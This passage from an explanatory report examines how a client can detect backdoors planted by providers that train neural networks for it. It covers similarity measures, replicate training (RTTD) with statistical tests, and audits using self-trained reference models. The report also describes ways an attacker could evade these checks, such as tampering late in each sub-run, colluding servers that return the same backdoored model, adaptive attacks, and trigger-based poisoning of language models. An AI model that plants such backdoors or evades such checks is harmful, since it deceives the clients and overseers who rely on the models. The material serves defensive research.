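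CKA can also change when behaviour doesn't. In *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2022) altered networks' activations in ways that changed the CKA value heavily, with little effect on how the networks behaved. A low CKA score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a returned model, but not proof that its answers are different. The usual CKA estimate is also inflated when there are few inputs (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026), so a client with a small sample should use the corrected version.

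### Do similar answers imply similar activations?

In general they don't, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks can give similar outputs by way of quite different activations. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that for some models, close logits do guarantee similar activations in the last layer before the logits. They first subtract from each model's logits their average, which removes the harmless constant, and then define

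(logit distance)² = average over inputs of ‖u − v‖²

To compare activations they use the mean canonical correlation. It equals 1 if a reversible linear transformation turns one model's activations into the other's, and it is lower the less well any such transformation fits. The theorem states that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (logit distance)² / (m × μ)

where m is the number of activations in the layer and μ is, roughly, how much the logits vary in the direction in which they vary least. If m is 2, μ is 4 and the squared logit distance is 0.8, the correlation must be at least 0.9.

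KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee in practice. Nielsen and colleagues show that the squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence, so a small logit distance ensures a small KL divergence. Their bound in the other direction assumes that neither model ever gives any class a probability below some τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4 × (log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For τ = 0.001 the multiplier is about 190,000, so even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would allow a squared logit distance of 19. KL divergence can stay small despite large logit differences when those differences are in very improbable classes, as in the photograph with logits (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2).

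The researchers saw the same gap in trained models. They trained small networks to imitate a teacher network on an artificial seven-class problem, some by minimising KL divergence and others by matching logits. The teacher and the imitators all classified about 99.9% of the test points correctly. The networks that matched logits had a mean canonical correlation with the teacher of 0.999, compared with 0.58 for those that minimised KL divergence.

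This is a good reason to ask a provider for logits, but it doesn't guarantee that a model has no backdoor. The theorem assumes that the model has more classes than activations in its last hidden layer, which is usually true of language models with large vocabularies but not of an image classifier with ten classes and dozens or hundreds of activations. The logit distance is also an average over ordinary inputs, so a small distance is weak evidence about how the models behave on triggered inputs.

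### Choosing the reference inputs

Every measure except weight distance depends on the inputs used. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that a high CKA score is normally no guarantee of similarity on inputs outside the sample. The same limit applies to label disagreement and Zest.

Deciding how many inputs to test is the easier part of the measurement. If two models disagree on 1% of ordinary photographs, a client who tests 128 of them has a 28% chance of finding no disagreement. With 1,000 photographs, the chance is less than one in 10,000.

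Choosing what kind of inputs to use is harder. Li and colleagues consider ordinary inputs uninformative, because unrelated classifiers all recognise a normal picture of a cat. In an example from the blog post *a better index of similarity*, networks of different designs had an average similarity of 0.67 on ordinary photographs, but a much lower one on images generated to contain only the features that one of the networks used.

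Berta and colleagues tested how the choice of reference inputs affects backdoor detection. They used the same 28 classifiers of ordinary photographs, half of them backdoored, and changed only the reference inputs. The comparison correctly labelled 26 of the 28 as backdoored or clean with held-out test photographs, 24 with the photographs used in training, and 21 with random noise. Guessing would average 14. Training photographs may do worse than test photographs because every network has already learned to answer them confidently. The researchers also generated inputs specifically to expose a backdoor.

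Inputs can also be too sensitive. A client needs inputs on which a backdoor changes the answers but random variation in training does not. Some methods for detecting stolen models use inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where a tiny change in the model flips the label. Berta and colleagues rejected this approach because starting the training from different random weights moves the boundaries a lot, so honestly trained models would seem unrelated.

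Song, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ModelGiF*, object that Zest and ModelDiff both describe a whole model by its behaviour around a few chosen points. They instead follow the gradient of the output along straight lines between inputs. This covers more of the input space, but the client still has to choose where the lines start and end.

### How much do honest runs differ?

Even honest providers who follow the same instructions return slightly different models, for several reasons.

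- **Data order.** Shuffling the examples changes the batches, so the gradients differ from the first step on, and every later step starts from slightly different weights.
- **Augmentation.** Training programs often crop, flip or shift each image at random, so two runs never use quite the same pictures.
- **Hardware.** Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a machine keeps three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Parallel processors may add in a different order each time.
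- **Starting weights.** Training from scratch usually begins with random weights, unless the client supplies them.

The distance between clean models is the noise floor. The instructions for the Zest software, *Zest-Model-Distance*, recommend training at least five pairs of models with the same settings but different random seeds, then dividing any measured distance by the average distance within those pairs. The instructions are for detecting stolen models, where a ratio below 1 is suspicious. A client concerned about backdoors would look for a ratio well above 1 instead.

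The client needs to know the spread of distances between clean models as well as their average. Suppose five pairs of clean models have Zest distances of 0.018, 0.020, 0.022, 0.024 and 0.026. Their average is 0.022, so the distance of 0.054 in the stop-sign example is about 2.5 times that and far outside the range. If the five distances were 0.004, 0.006, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.060, the average and the ratio would be the same, but one clean pair would be further apart than the suspect pair, so the client could conclude nothing from the distance of 0.054.

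The client can reduce the distances between clean models by controlling the training more tightly. Jia and colleagues had every server start from the same saved weights and train for only a short stretch, and the distances between clean models stayed small whether the stretch was 400 or 4,000 steps. The stage of training mattered more than the length of the stretch. When the stretch began from random weights, the first few batches could make honest runs diverge, whereas runs that began later tended to converge to the same loss minimum. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 also had a strong effect, making the distances between clean models vary so much that the researchers could no longer reliably pick out the clean group.

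## How does repeating parts of the training elsewhere expose a tampered model?

Honest servers that start from the same saved weights and train briefly on the same data return models that behave almost alike. Jia and colleagues used this fact to build a detection method called "Replicate Training To Detect" (RTTD). One server does all the training, and the client has other servers repeat parts of it. The client checks whether the first server's results resemble those of the honest servers. The client doesn't know beforehand which servers are honest, so it has to work that out from the returned models.

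### An idea from software testing

RTTD adapts differential testing, a way of finding bugs in software. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run. Testing a compiler takes a lot of work because someone has to determine the right result of every test. McKeeman's team generated test programs at random and gave each one to several compilers. A person only had to check a test if one compiler's result differed from the others, because that compiler might have a bug.

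Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, reported finding more than 325 bugs this way over three years. One compiler, shipped with a version of Ubuntu Linux, mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. If two compilers disagree, the tester knows only that one of them is wrong, but with three or more the tester can take a vote.

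A client who outsources training has a similar problem. Nobody can say in advance which weights the training should produce, but several servers can do the same job. Correct compilers must agree exactly on any program that has a single meaning, and Yang and colleagues took great care to generate only such programs because the C standard lets correct compilers differ on some others. Honest training runs are harder to compare because they almost never agree exactly, so RTTD measures the distance between results and applies a statistical test.

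### The procedure

1. The client chooses a primary server and gives it the training job and the starting weights. The server trains for k steps, which make up one sub-run, and returns the weights. The client saves them and orders the next sub-run from that point. A job of T steps takes T/k sub-runs.
2. The client picks m of the sub-runs to check, at moments the primary server cannot predict. For each of these, it sends the same starting weights and instructions to n − 1 other servers.
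3. The client now has n versions of the sub-run's result. It measures the distance between every pair, usually with Zest, which compares how models respond to partly masked images. This gives n(n − 1)/2 distances.
4. The client looks for the distances between honest servers. If at least a share r of the servers is honest, there are at least h = r·n honest servers and h(h − 1)/2 honest pairs. The client sorts all the distances and finds the run of h(h − 1)/2 neighbouring values with the lowest variance.
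5. An honest primary server should have h − 1 distances to other honest servers. The client sorts the primary server's distances and tests whether any h − 1 neighbouring values could come from the same source as the group in step 4.
6. If they could, the client accepts the sub-run and orders the next one. If not, it treats the primary server as malicious.

The client can also run steps 5 and 6 for any of the other servers. It holds the weights from the start and end of every sub-run, so it could wait for the primary server's result before deciding whether to check that result.

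The verdict applies only to one sub-run, not the whole model. All the servers start a checked sub-run from the same weights, so a backdoor already in those weights doesn't make the primary server stand out. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, honest servers that continued from a backdoored model still passed. This is fair to those servers, but a client can't rule out a backdoor by checking only the last stretch of training.

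If k were 1, the servers would have almost no room to diverge, apart from small differences in hardware and software. But the client would have to download the weights after every step, and some providers may refuse such short jobs. Most of the CIFAR-10 experiments set k to 2,000 steps, or about five passes through the data.

### Finding the honest pairs

Suppose a client uses six servers and knows that at least four are honest. A is the primary server. A, B, C and D are honest, while E and F have each put in a different backdoor. The client doesn't know any of this, and sees only these invented distances:

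| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (primary) | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| B | | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| C | | | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| D | | | | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| E | | | | | 0.42 |

Four honest servers form 4 × 3/2 = 6 pairs, so the client looks for the tightest group of six among the 15 distances. From smallest to largest, the distances are 0.020, 0.021, 0.022, 0.023, 0.024, 0.025, 0.12, 0.14 and so on up to 0.42. The first six have a standard deviation of 0.0017. Shifting the group by one place replaces 0.020 with 0.12 and raises the standard deviation to 0.036, and every later group of six is even more spread out. The client therefore takes the first six distances as the honest group, and these are in fact the distances between servers A, B, C and D.

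The client looks for the tightest group because honest models differ only through randomness in training, while each backdoor changes its model differently. In this example, the honest models' distances are also the smallest, but the client doesn't rely on that.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The client now needs a rule for deciding whether the primary server's distances belong with the honest group. Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers without assuming that either follows a bell curve. For every value x, find the share of each set that is at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

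D = maximum over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution of values and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same source. The client rejects the primary server if the p-value is below 0.01 for every group of distances tried in step 5. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the condition the wrong way round and calls the server benign when the p-value is below 0.01. The paper's text uses the rule given here.)

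Server A should have three distances to other honest servers, and its three smallest are 0.020, 0.022 and 0.024. One third of A's distances and one sixth of the honest group's are at or below 0.020, a gap of 1/6. No gap is larger, so D is 1/6. The p-value is 1, so A passes.

If E had been the primary server, its three smallest distances would be 0.12, 0.14 and 0.17, all far above the honest group, so D would be 1. But the test still couldn't reject E. There are 84 ways to choose three numbers out of nine, and if all nine came from the same source, each choice would be equally likely to be E's. Two of the choices, the three lowest and the three highest, give a D of 1, so the p-value is 2/84, or about 0.024, which is above the threshold. Since D can't be larger than 1, the test could never reject a malicious server, however strange its model.

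The formal test needs more honest servers, as the same calculation for other numbers shows:

| Honest servers | Honest pairs | Distances from the primary server to other honest servers | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Jia and colleagues got p-values of about 0.2 for backdoored models in a trial with only five servers. Five honest servers are enough in theory, but reliable detection took about six in the experiments.

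The p-value threshold of 0.01 is a reasonable cut-off, but only experiments can show how often it leads to mistakes. The share of honest servers that the client wrongly rejects may not be 1%, because the p-value assumes two independent sets of numbers, and an honest primary server's distances are normally part of the group that the client compares them with. The client also picks that group for its low variance, and each model contributes to several distances.

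### What the client has to assume

The client must know a lower bound on the share of honest servers, because this sets the size of the group it looks for. If D in the example were also malicious, with its own backdoor, only three honest pairs would remain, so any group of six distances would include at least three that involve a backdoored model. A cautious client could assume that fewer servers are honest, but it would have fewer distances to test. If it assumed three honest servers when there were four, the smallest possible p-value would rise from 0.024 to 0.2.

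Honest servers don't have to be in the majority. Jia and colleagues compared eight clean and eight backdoored networks. Only 28 of the 120 comparisons paired two clean networks, but the clean networks still formed the tightest group because the backdoored ones also differed from one another.

That result also assumes that the malicious servers don't collude and that each uses a different backdoor. Suppose a client with six servers expects three to be honest, and the other three all return the same backdoored model. The three distances among the colluders are all 0, so their variance is 0 too. The client would mistake the colluders for the honest group and accept any of them as the primary server.

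Software testers make a similar assumption when they compare the outputs of several compilers and treat the majority result as correct. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, and they suggest that this is because compilers differ so much internally. But they also cite an older experiment in which separately written programs shared many errors. The assumption is less safe for outsourced training because attackers can coordinate, whereas compiler bugs are accidental. For example, someone who controls accounts at several providers could plant the same backdoor through all of them.

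Honest providers could also all use the same compromised training software without knowing it, in which case their models might agree closely and all contain the backdoor. Jia and colleagues exclude attacks on software and hardware from their study.

Using several providers has another drawback for a client with sensitive data, since every server that repeats a sub-run needs the training data.

### What the checks cost and what they catch

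Each checked sub-run makes n − 1 extra servers train for k steps, so m checks cost

extra training steps = m·k·(n − 1)

To find the chance of catching an attack, suppose that the attacker needs to tamper with only one training step. That step falls in one of the T/k sub-runs, and the client checks m of them at random. The chance that it checks the right one is

m ÷ (T/k) = m·k/T

Jia and colleagues give the example of a job with 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps, or 90,000 steps in all. If the client checks five sub-runs, it repeats 10,000 steps and has an 11% chance of checking the one the attacker tampered with. With three servers, the extra training is 2 × 10,000 steps, or 22% of a full run. With sixteen servers it is 167%, which brings the total to more than two and a half full runs. Adding servers makes each check more reliable but doesn't make the client more likely to check the tampered sub-run.

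Measuring the distances also takes computing power. Running a network on a batch of images takes about a third as much computation as training it on that batch. With Zest's default of 128,000 queries per model and batches of 128 images, evaluating one model takes about as much computation as 333 training steps. Five checks with three servers would add computation equal to about 6% of a full training run, or about 30% with sixteen servers.

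An 11% chance is poor protection against a single act of tampering. To raise it to 95%, the client would have to repeat 43 of the 45 sub-runs. The odds improve quickly if the attacker has to tamper more often. With tampering in 10 sub-runs, the chance that all five checks miss them is

35/45 × 34/44 × 33/43 × 32/42 × 31/41 ≈ 0.27

so the chance that at least one check finds a tampered sub-run is about 73%.

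| Tampered sub-runs, out of 45 | Chance of checking at least one, with 5 checks | With 10 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 22% |
| 2 | 21% | 40% |
| 5 | 46% | 73% |
| 10 | 73% | 94% |
| 20 | 96% | 99.9% |

These figures assume that the test always recognises a tampered sub-run when the client checks it.

Using shorter sub-runs can raise the chance of checking one that was tampered with, without any extra training. The client could divide the same job into 225 sub-runs of 400 steps and check 25 of them, which still repeats 10,000 steps. If the attacker needs to tamper throughout the equivalent of 10 long sub-runs, 50 of the short ones are affected, and the chance of checking at least one of them rises from 73% to 99.9%. But if the attacker needs only a few steps at each of 10 points, just 10 of the 225 sub-runs are affected and the chance is about 70%. The client would also have to download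 and compare five times as many saved models.

### Why an attacker may have to tamper repeatedly

When a malicious server returns to honest training, the updates no longer reinforce the attacker's answers, but they still change weights that the backdoor depends on. The attack success rate therefore tends to fall. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, which often happens when a network stops training on one task and starts training on another. Jia and colleagues confirmed that a small image network trained on CIFAR-10 loses backdoors that a server inserts only at the very beginning of training.

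In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this can happen. They put a three-by-three-pixel patch backdoor into ResNet-18, also on CIFAR-10, and counted it as working if its attack success rate was at least 50%. Two malicious training steps were enough to insert it, and it then kept working for about 27 honest steps. In a sub-run of 2,000 steps, such a backdoor could appear and fade before the server returned the weights. A check might then find nothing, but the backdoor would no longer work either.

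Forgetting forces a server to tamper repeatedly only if the server doesn't know when training will end. Otherwise, it could put the backdoor in just before the end. RTTD therefore sends the primary server one sub-run at a time without saying how many there will be. If a backdoor fades within 27 steps, the server would have to tamper near the end of every sub-run to be sure of delivering a working one, so any sub-run chosen for checking would have been tampered with. Seddik and colleagues also rely on keeping the end of training secret, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew the last step could avoid the effects of forgetting.

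In practice, the server might guess when training is about to end, because clients commonly lower the learning rate as training goes on and the server sees the rate for each sub-run. A client can guard against this by always including the last sub-run among those it checks, which takes no more work than checking any other.

The argument from forgetting is weaker for large language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training the model on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, and its pace depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training. In one of their three set-ups, the rate fell faster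 at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

An attacker who controls the training could try different mixtures and use the one that produces the most durable backdoor. If that backdoor lasted until delivery, tampering with one of the 45 sub-runs would be enough. A client who checked five at random would have only an 11% chance of checking the tampered one.

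## How reliably does repeated training identify malicious servers?

The detection probabilities calculated so far assume that the client recognises every tampered sub-run it checks. Jia and colleagues tested this assumption, mostly on small image classifiers. In their main experiment, RTTD correctly classified 239 of 240 servers.

### The main experiment

Sixteen servers trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Each server was a separate machine with its own random seed. They all started from the same weights, saved halfway through a 200-epoch job (200 passes through the data), and trained for 2,000 steps. Eight servers were honest. Each of the other eight planted its own backdoor: a patch in one of three designs, image warping, colour reduction, blending, or a learned invisible trigger from one of two kinds of network.

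Jia and colleagues measured the Zest distances between the 16 returned models and tested every server in turn as if it were the primary one. They did this 15 times, varying the dataset, the training settings and whether the starting weights already contained a backdoor. A server failed the test if its p-value was below 0.01.

| Starting weights | Servers | Average p-value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
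| Clean | Honest | 0.689 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| Clean | Malicious | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Backdoored | Honest | 0.653 | 0.148 | 0.988 |
| Backdoored | Malicious | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

RTTD's one wrong verdict was on the honest server with a p-value of 0.002, so it caught all 120 malicious servers and passed 119 of the 120 honest ones. The table shows that the 99.6% in Jia and colleagues' abstract is the share of all 240 servers that the method judged correctly. They write that half of the providers inserted backdoors and that the method correctly identified 99.6% "of them", which sounds as if it missed a few malicious servers. The actual result is better for a client, since a missed backdoor usually does more harm than a false alarm.

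But false alarms add up over a long job. If the true false-alarm rate is one in 120 and the checks are independent, an honest primary server has a 4% chance of failing at least one of five checks and a 19% chance with 25 checks. A client who checks many short sub-runs should probably repeat a failed check before dismissing the server.

If the 120 malicious servers had been independent, catching them all would make a miss rate above 2.5% unlikely. But the same eight attacks appeared in every run, and some were closely related. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that existing detectors did well on standard benchmarks but had much more trouble with backdoors that came from unusually heavy or light training on poisoned data. RTTD may be less affected because it doesn't look for a known sign of a backdoor. When Jia and colleagues had the malicious servers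 train more gently than instructed, the honest models still formed the tightest group. Even so, the result is stronger evidence about these eight attacks than about attacks in general.

### Other networks and other ways to compare

RTTD also worked on another network, VGG-11, trained to recognise German traffic signs. That task is close to the carmaker's, although VGG-11 is small by current standards.

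A larger test used VGG-19, an existing network with 72.39% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The servers trained it for another 5,000 steps, or about one epoch. The honest models again grouped together. The researchers left out the colour-reduction attack because it ran out of memory, and they had to adapt most of the other attacks to such a large collection. They aimed only for attack success rates well above random guessing, so the experiment doesn't show how well RTTD would work against attacks designed for ImageNet.

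The choice of distance measure mattered little as long as the servers didn't know about the test. On CIFAR-10, the honest models formed a separate group under all five measures that Jia and colleagues tried: Zest, the cosine distance between logits, CKA, and the cosine distance between weights with and without reordering the neurons. This seems to be largely because every server started from the same weights, which kept the honest models close enough together to be identified with even a crude measure.

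Repeating the training is not enough by itself. In another version of the method, the client runs Neural Cleanse on every returned model and averages the sizes of the smallest alterations over all the classes. It flags any model whose average is more than two median absolute deviations from the median. With 30 clean and 15 backdoored models, this version caught several attacks but missed servers that weakened the signal Neural Cleanse detects. It also needs most of the servers to be honest, because otherwise the median might come from a backdoored model.

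### Checks at the start of training

RTTD is much less accurate when the checked sub-run starts from random weights. In their appendix, Jia and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.0% for this case. Guessing would score 50% if half the servers were honest. In the main text they mention only one wrong verdict among 32 models in the early stages, which would be 97% accuracy. The two figures presumably come from different sets of trials, and a cautious client should plan with the lower one. Many of the errors may be false alarms, since some clean models had lower p-values at this stage. If all of them were, and half the servers were honest, the client would reject about half of the honest ones.

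Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied why early training is so unpredictable. They made two copies of a ResNet-20 network, slightly altered the weights of one, and trained both on CIFAR-10 with the same data order and other random choices. They then measured how far the loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large rise means that the copies settled in different low points of the loss.

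Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to separate the copies. The same change had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training, the equivalent of one epoch in a 200-epoch job. Reordering the neurons didn't bring the copies back together, and their internal activations also differed, so they had probably learned to behave differently. Models from honest servers that shuffle their data differ by far more than one weight after the first step, so it isn't surprising that they drift apart.

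Jia and colleagues tested RTTD at five stages of training. From the 50th epoch on, the distances between honest models were consistently similar. The learning rate of 0.1, which scattered the honest models, caused problems even halfway through training. Jia and colleagues call this a minor limitation because the client sets the learning rate, and 0.01 also gave better accuracy on this job. Many training plans start with a high rate and lower it later, which is another reason not to rely on early checks. Kwok and colleagues found that raising the learning rate more slowly at the beginning, or using larger batches, made training more stable, but even the most stable combination they tried was still unstable at the start.

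Sub-runs of 400 to 4,000 steps gave similar results, so the client can choose a length based mainly on the compute required and the chance of checking a tampered part of training.

An early backdoor fades only if honest training follows, so weak early checks can still matter even though early backdoors faded when Jia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Seddik and colleagues found that their patch backdoor lasted for about 27 honest steps. They also simulated 100 trainers, with one chosen at random to carry out each step. When half were malicious and kept replanting the backdoor, the attack success rate was 99.5% after 10,000 steps. A malicious primary server has even more control, because it carries out every step. A client who skips the early checks is relying on the later ones to catch the server when it renews the backdoor.

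Clients who start from a pre-trained model avoid random weights. Kwok and colleagues found that such models are usually far more stable, but that more pre-training doesn't always help. On two of the language tasks they tried, the versions of the language model BERT that were pre-trained longest were the least stable. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model that generates text, on mathematics problems. A client who outsources the fine-tuning of a language model should therefore measure how much honestly trained copies diverge.

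### Why the client needs about six honest servers

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the order of the distances, so the lowest p-value it can reach depends entirely on how many distances there are.

With h honest servers, the client compares a = h(h − 1)/2 honest distances with b = h − 1 distances from the server it is testing. The earlier count for four honest servers follows a standard method, which Viehmann (2021) explains in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values*, and it extends to any number:

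smallest possible p-value = 2 / C(a + b, b)

Here C(a + b, b) is the number of ways to choose b places out of a + b. For five honest servers, the formula gives 2/1,001 ≈ 0.002, so five should be enough to get below the threshold of 0.01. The formula also explains why backdoored models had p-values of about 0.2 in the trial with five servers, since that is the lowest value possible with three honest servers.

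In practice they needed six honest servers to bring the accuracy above 95%. They varied the total number of servers and found what share had to be honest to pass that threshold. The share fell from 75% to 27.3% as the total grew, but every percentage in their table works out to six honest servers, from six out of eight to six out of 22.

The reason may be that backdoored models aren't always completely separate from honest ones. With five honest servers, the client tests four distances. If one of them falls in the honest range, the p-value can rise to 46/1,001 ≈ 0.046, and the malicious server passes. With six honest servers, the client tests five distances. One distance in the honest range can then raise the p-value only to 136/15,504 ≈ 0.0088, which is low enough to reject the server. Two could raise it to 0.11.

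These margins are so narrow that the method of calculating the p-value matters. Software sometimes uses an approximate formula meant for large samples. With six honest servers and one stray distance, this formula can give a p-value of 0.016 instead of 0.0088, and the malicious server would pass. Viehmann cites a study from the 1950s that found the approximation "highly inaccurate" even for samples of 12 to 18 values, so a client should use exact p-values.

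The threshold can't be adjusted much either. Jia and colleagues point out that lowering it to 0.001 would have removed their one error without causing others. This holds with eight honest servers, but with five the p-value can't go below 0.002, so the client could never reject a server at that threshold.

### Is the p-value a false-alarm rate?

The threshold of 0.01 may not give a false-alarm rate of 1%, because the test is designed to compare two independent samples, according to the software library SciPy. If one honest model is slightly unusual, all of its distances increase together, and the test treats them as separate evidence even though they have a single cause.

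Counting servers instead of distances gives a very different result. Suppose a client compares seven models, all from honest servers. One of them must be the furthest from the rest, and each has a one in seven chance (0.14) of being that model. But if the client has assumed that only six of the servers are honest, the test can give the furthest model a p-value of 2/15,504, or about 0.0001, even if it is only a little further away than the others. To get a p-value below 0.01 by rank alone, the client would need more than 100 servers.

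The most convincing evidence in the experiments is the size of the gap between honest and malicious models, but this size doesn't affect the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test result once the two sets no longer overlap. To express that evidence as a probability, a client needs to know how often honest models deviate by a given distance, and estimating this takes many honest runs.

Choosing the honest group from the same distances being tested creates another problem. Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary*, show what can happen in a simpler case. They drew 2,000 samples of 100 numbers from a normal distribution and tested whether each sample fitted that distribution, with a threshold meant to reject 5%. The test rejected 5.1% when they compared the samples with the true distribution, but practically none when they first estimated the mean and variance from each sample.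 They corrected this by simulating new samples and repeating the estimation for each one, which raised the rate to 4.4%.

RTTD's selection step is different and could make the test too strict or too lenient. Looking for the tightest group may exclude honest distances at the edges, which would make some honest servers look suspicious. But an honest server's own distances are usually part of the group, and the server passes if any of several sets of its distances fits. The main experiment suggests that the test is lenient overall, because honest servers' p-values averaged 0.689 and 0.653, while an exact test would give an average of about 0.5. The false alarm rate of one in 120 is close to the nominal 1%, but it is based on a single event and so is not a reliable estimate.

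### Clients with few servers

For clients who can't find six honest servers, Jia and colleagues replace the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with one that accounts for the size of the gap. This test uses the anomaly index from Neural Cleanse, which measures how far a value is from the median in units based on the median absolute deviation.

1. Find the tightest group of distances, as before.
2. Take the h − 1 distances of the server under test that are closest to this group, and calculate the anomaly index of each relative to the group.
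3. Find the third quartile of these indexes, the point below which three quarters of them lie.
4. Reject the server if the third quartile is higher than the largest index of any distance within the group.

In the earlier example with six servers, A to D were honest and E and F were malicious. The distances between the honest servers were 0.020, 0.021, 0.022, 0.023, 0.024 and 0.025. Their median is 0.0225, their median absolute deviation is 0.0015, and their largest index is 1.1. The indices of server A's three closest distances have a third quartile of 0.9, so A passes. Server E's three closest distances were 0.12, 0.14 and 0.17. Their indices have a third quartile of about 60, so E fails by a wide margin, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could not have rejected it.

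This substitute test classified every server correctly in trials with at least five servers. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the third quartile is an arbitrary choice based on their own results, and don't claim it would suit other settings.

The only experiment on text also had few servers. Five fine-tuned BERT to sort news articles by topic, and two of these were malicious. One used a few special words as the trigger, and the other used Hidden Killer, an attack whose trigger is a type of sentence structure. Jia and colleagues report that RTTD classified all five servers correctly. With three honest servers, however, the p-value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't go below 0.2, so the verdicts must rest on some other rule, perhaps the substitute test. The experiment shows that a backdoor can make a text classifier stand out from honest copies, but five verdicts are too few to estimate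 an error rate. It also gives no evidence about models that generate text, for which Zest has no equivalent.

### Three servers and repeated jobs

If only two of three servers are honest, there is only one honest pair, and a single distance can't form a group. A lone honest server has no honest partner for comparison, so Jia and colleagues claim too much when they write in their conclusion that RTTD works with three or more servers as long as not all of them are malicious.

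Their solution for three servers is to send the same job to each server several times. They tested this with five jobs per server, which gave 15 models. The malicious server returned the same backdoored model for all five of its jobs, so in effect this was also a test of collusion. The 105 pairs of models were of three kinds:

| Pair | Number | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest models | 45 | Small and similar |
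| An honest and a backdoored model | 50 | Larger, but also grouped together |
| Two copies of the backdoored model | 10 | Practically zero |

RTTD identified the malicious server by searching for the tightest group of 45 distances, which turned out to be those of the honest pairs. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the honest majority. A majority ensures that the copies alone can't form a large enough group, since they make up only 10 pairs. But the 50 mixed pairs could have formed one, and their distances were similar because they all included the same backdoored model. The method succeeded because the honest pairs' distances were even more similar. That might not hold with a different backdoor or a noisier training job.

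If there were as many copies as honest models, the client would mistake the copies for the honest group, as in the earlier example of three colluders among six servers. Repeating jobs therefore lets a client use fewer providers, but most of them must be honest. Jia and colleagues also warn that a server that knew about the repetition might find ways to exploit it.

### Servers that know the test

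The malicious servers in the main experiment did not try to evade RTTD. Jia and colleagues also studied servers that knew which distance the client would use and had unlimited computing power. These servers could defeat weight distance, so the researchers recommend Zest, even though weight distance worked well against uninformed servers.

Against Zest, the researchers tried two of the backdoors with two levels of knowledge. Some servers knew only the measure, while others also knew the exact reference inputs. For each of the four combinations, they report the best of five attempts. The servers brought their models closer to clean ones, but never into the range of distances between two clean models. Most of these attempts used the traffic-sign network, and an attempt with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 also failed.

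Knowing the exact reference inputs helped the attacker very little. Jia and colleagues suspect this is because research datasets are so uniform that an attacker's guesses closely resemble the real inputs. If they are right, a client with similarly uniform data gains little by keeping the inputs secret, though secrecy might matter more with more varied data.

Failed attacks like these show that evasion is not easy by the methods the researchers tried, but they don't rule out other methods. The people who designed the defence also designed the attacks, and a later attacker can build on their attempts and needs to succeed only once. There is even less evidence for CKA, because Jia and colleagues did not identify an informed attack to try on it.

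In *OVIG*, an outside group (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has since tested RTTD and two other ways of verifying outsourced training against an attacker who knew the rules. The attacker got past each of the three in at least one setting. The attack could change chosen predictions while leaving overall benchmark scores almost the same. Su and colleagues had an interest in finding weaknesses in these methods because they were presenting a rival one, which the attacker never got past in their tests. Their results mean that a client can't treat the negative results with Zest as a guarantee, and should put much less trust in a passed check if the server may have prepared for it, though success in one setting doesn't mean that RTTD usually fails.

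## Can an auditor test a provider against models it trained itself?

RTTD needs about six honest servers, which the client has to find among outside companies. An organisation with computers it trusts can instead train the honest copies itself. Berta and colleagues designed a test that works this way for a consumer protection authority, which orders a training job while posing as an ordinary customer. They call it mystery shopping, after inspectors who visit shops disguised as customers.

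1. The authority chooses a job, which consists of labelled images, a network architecture and all the training settings.
2. It trains 14 clean models to exactly this recipe on its own computers, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data.
3. It trains another 14 models with a backdoor in each. Together, the 28 models form the reference pool.
4. It orders the same job from the provider, probably through a subcontractor who hides its identity.
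5. It measures how far the returned model is from the clean models in the pool, and flags the model if the distance is above a threshold.

In RTTD, all the servers continue training briefly from the same saved weights. Here every model starts from different random weights and trains to the end, so honest models can differ much more. The authority uses the 14 clean models to gauge how much honest models do differ.

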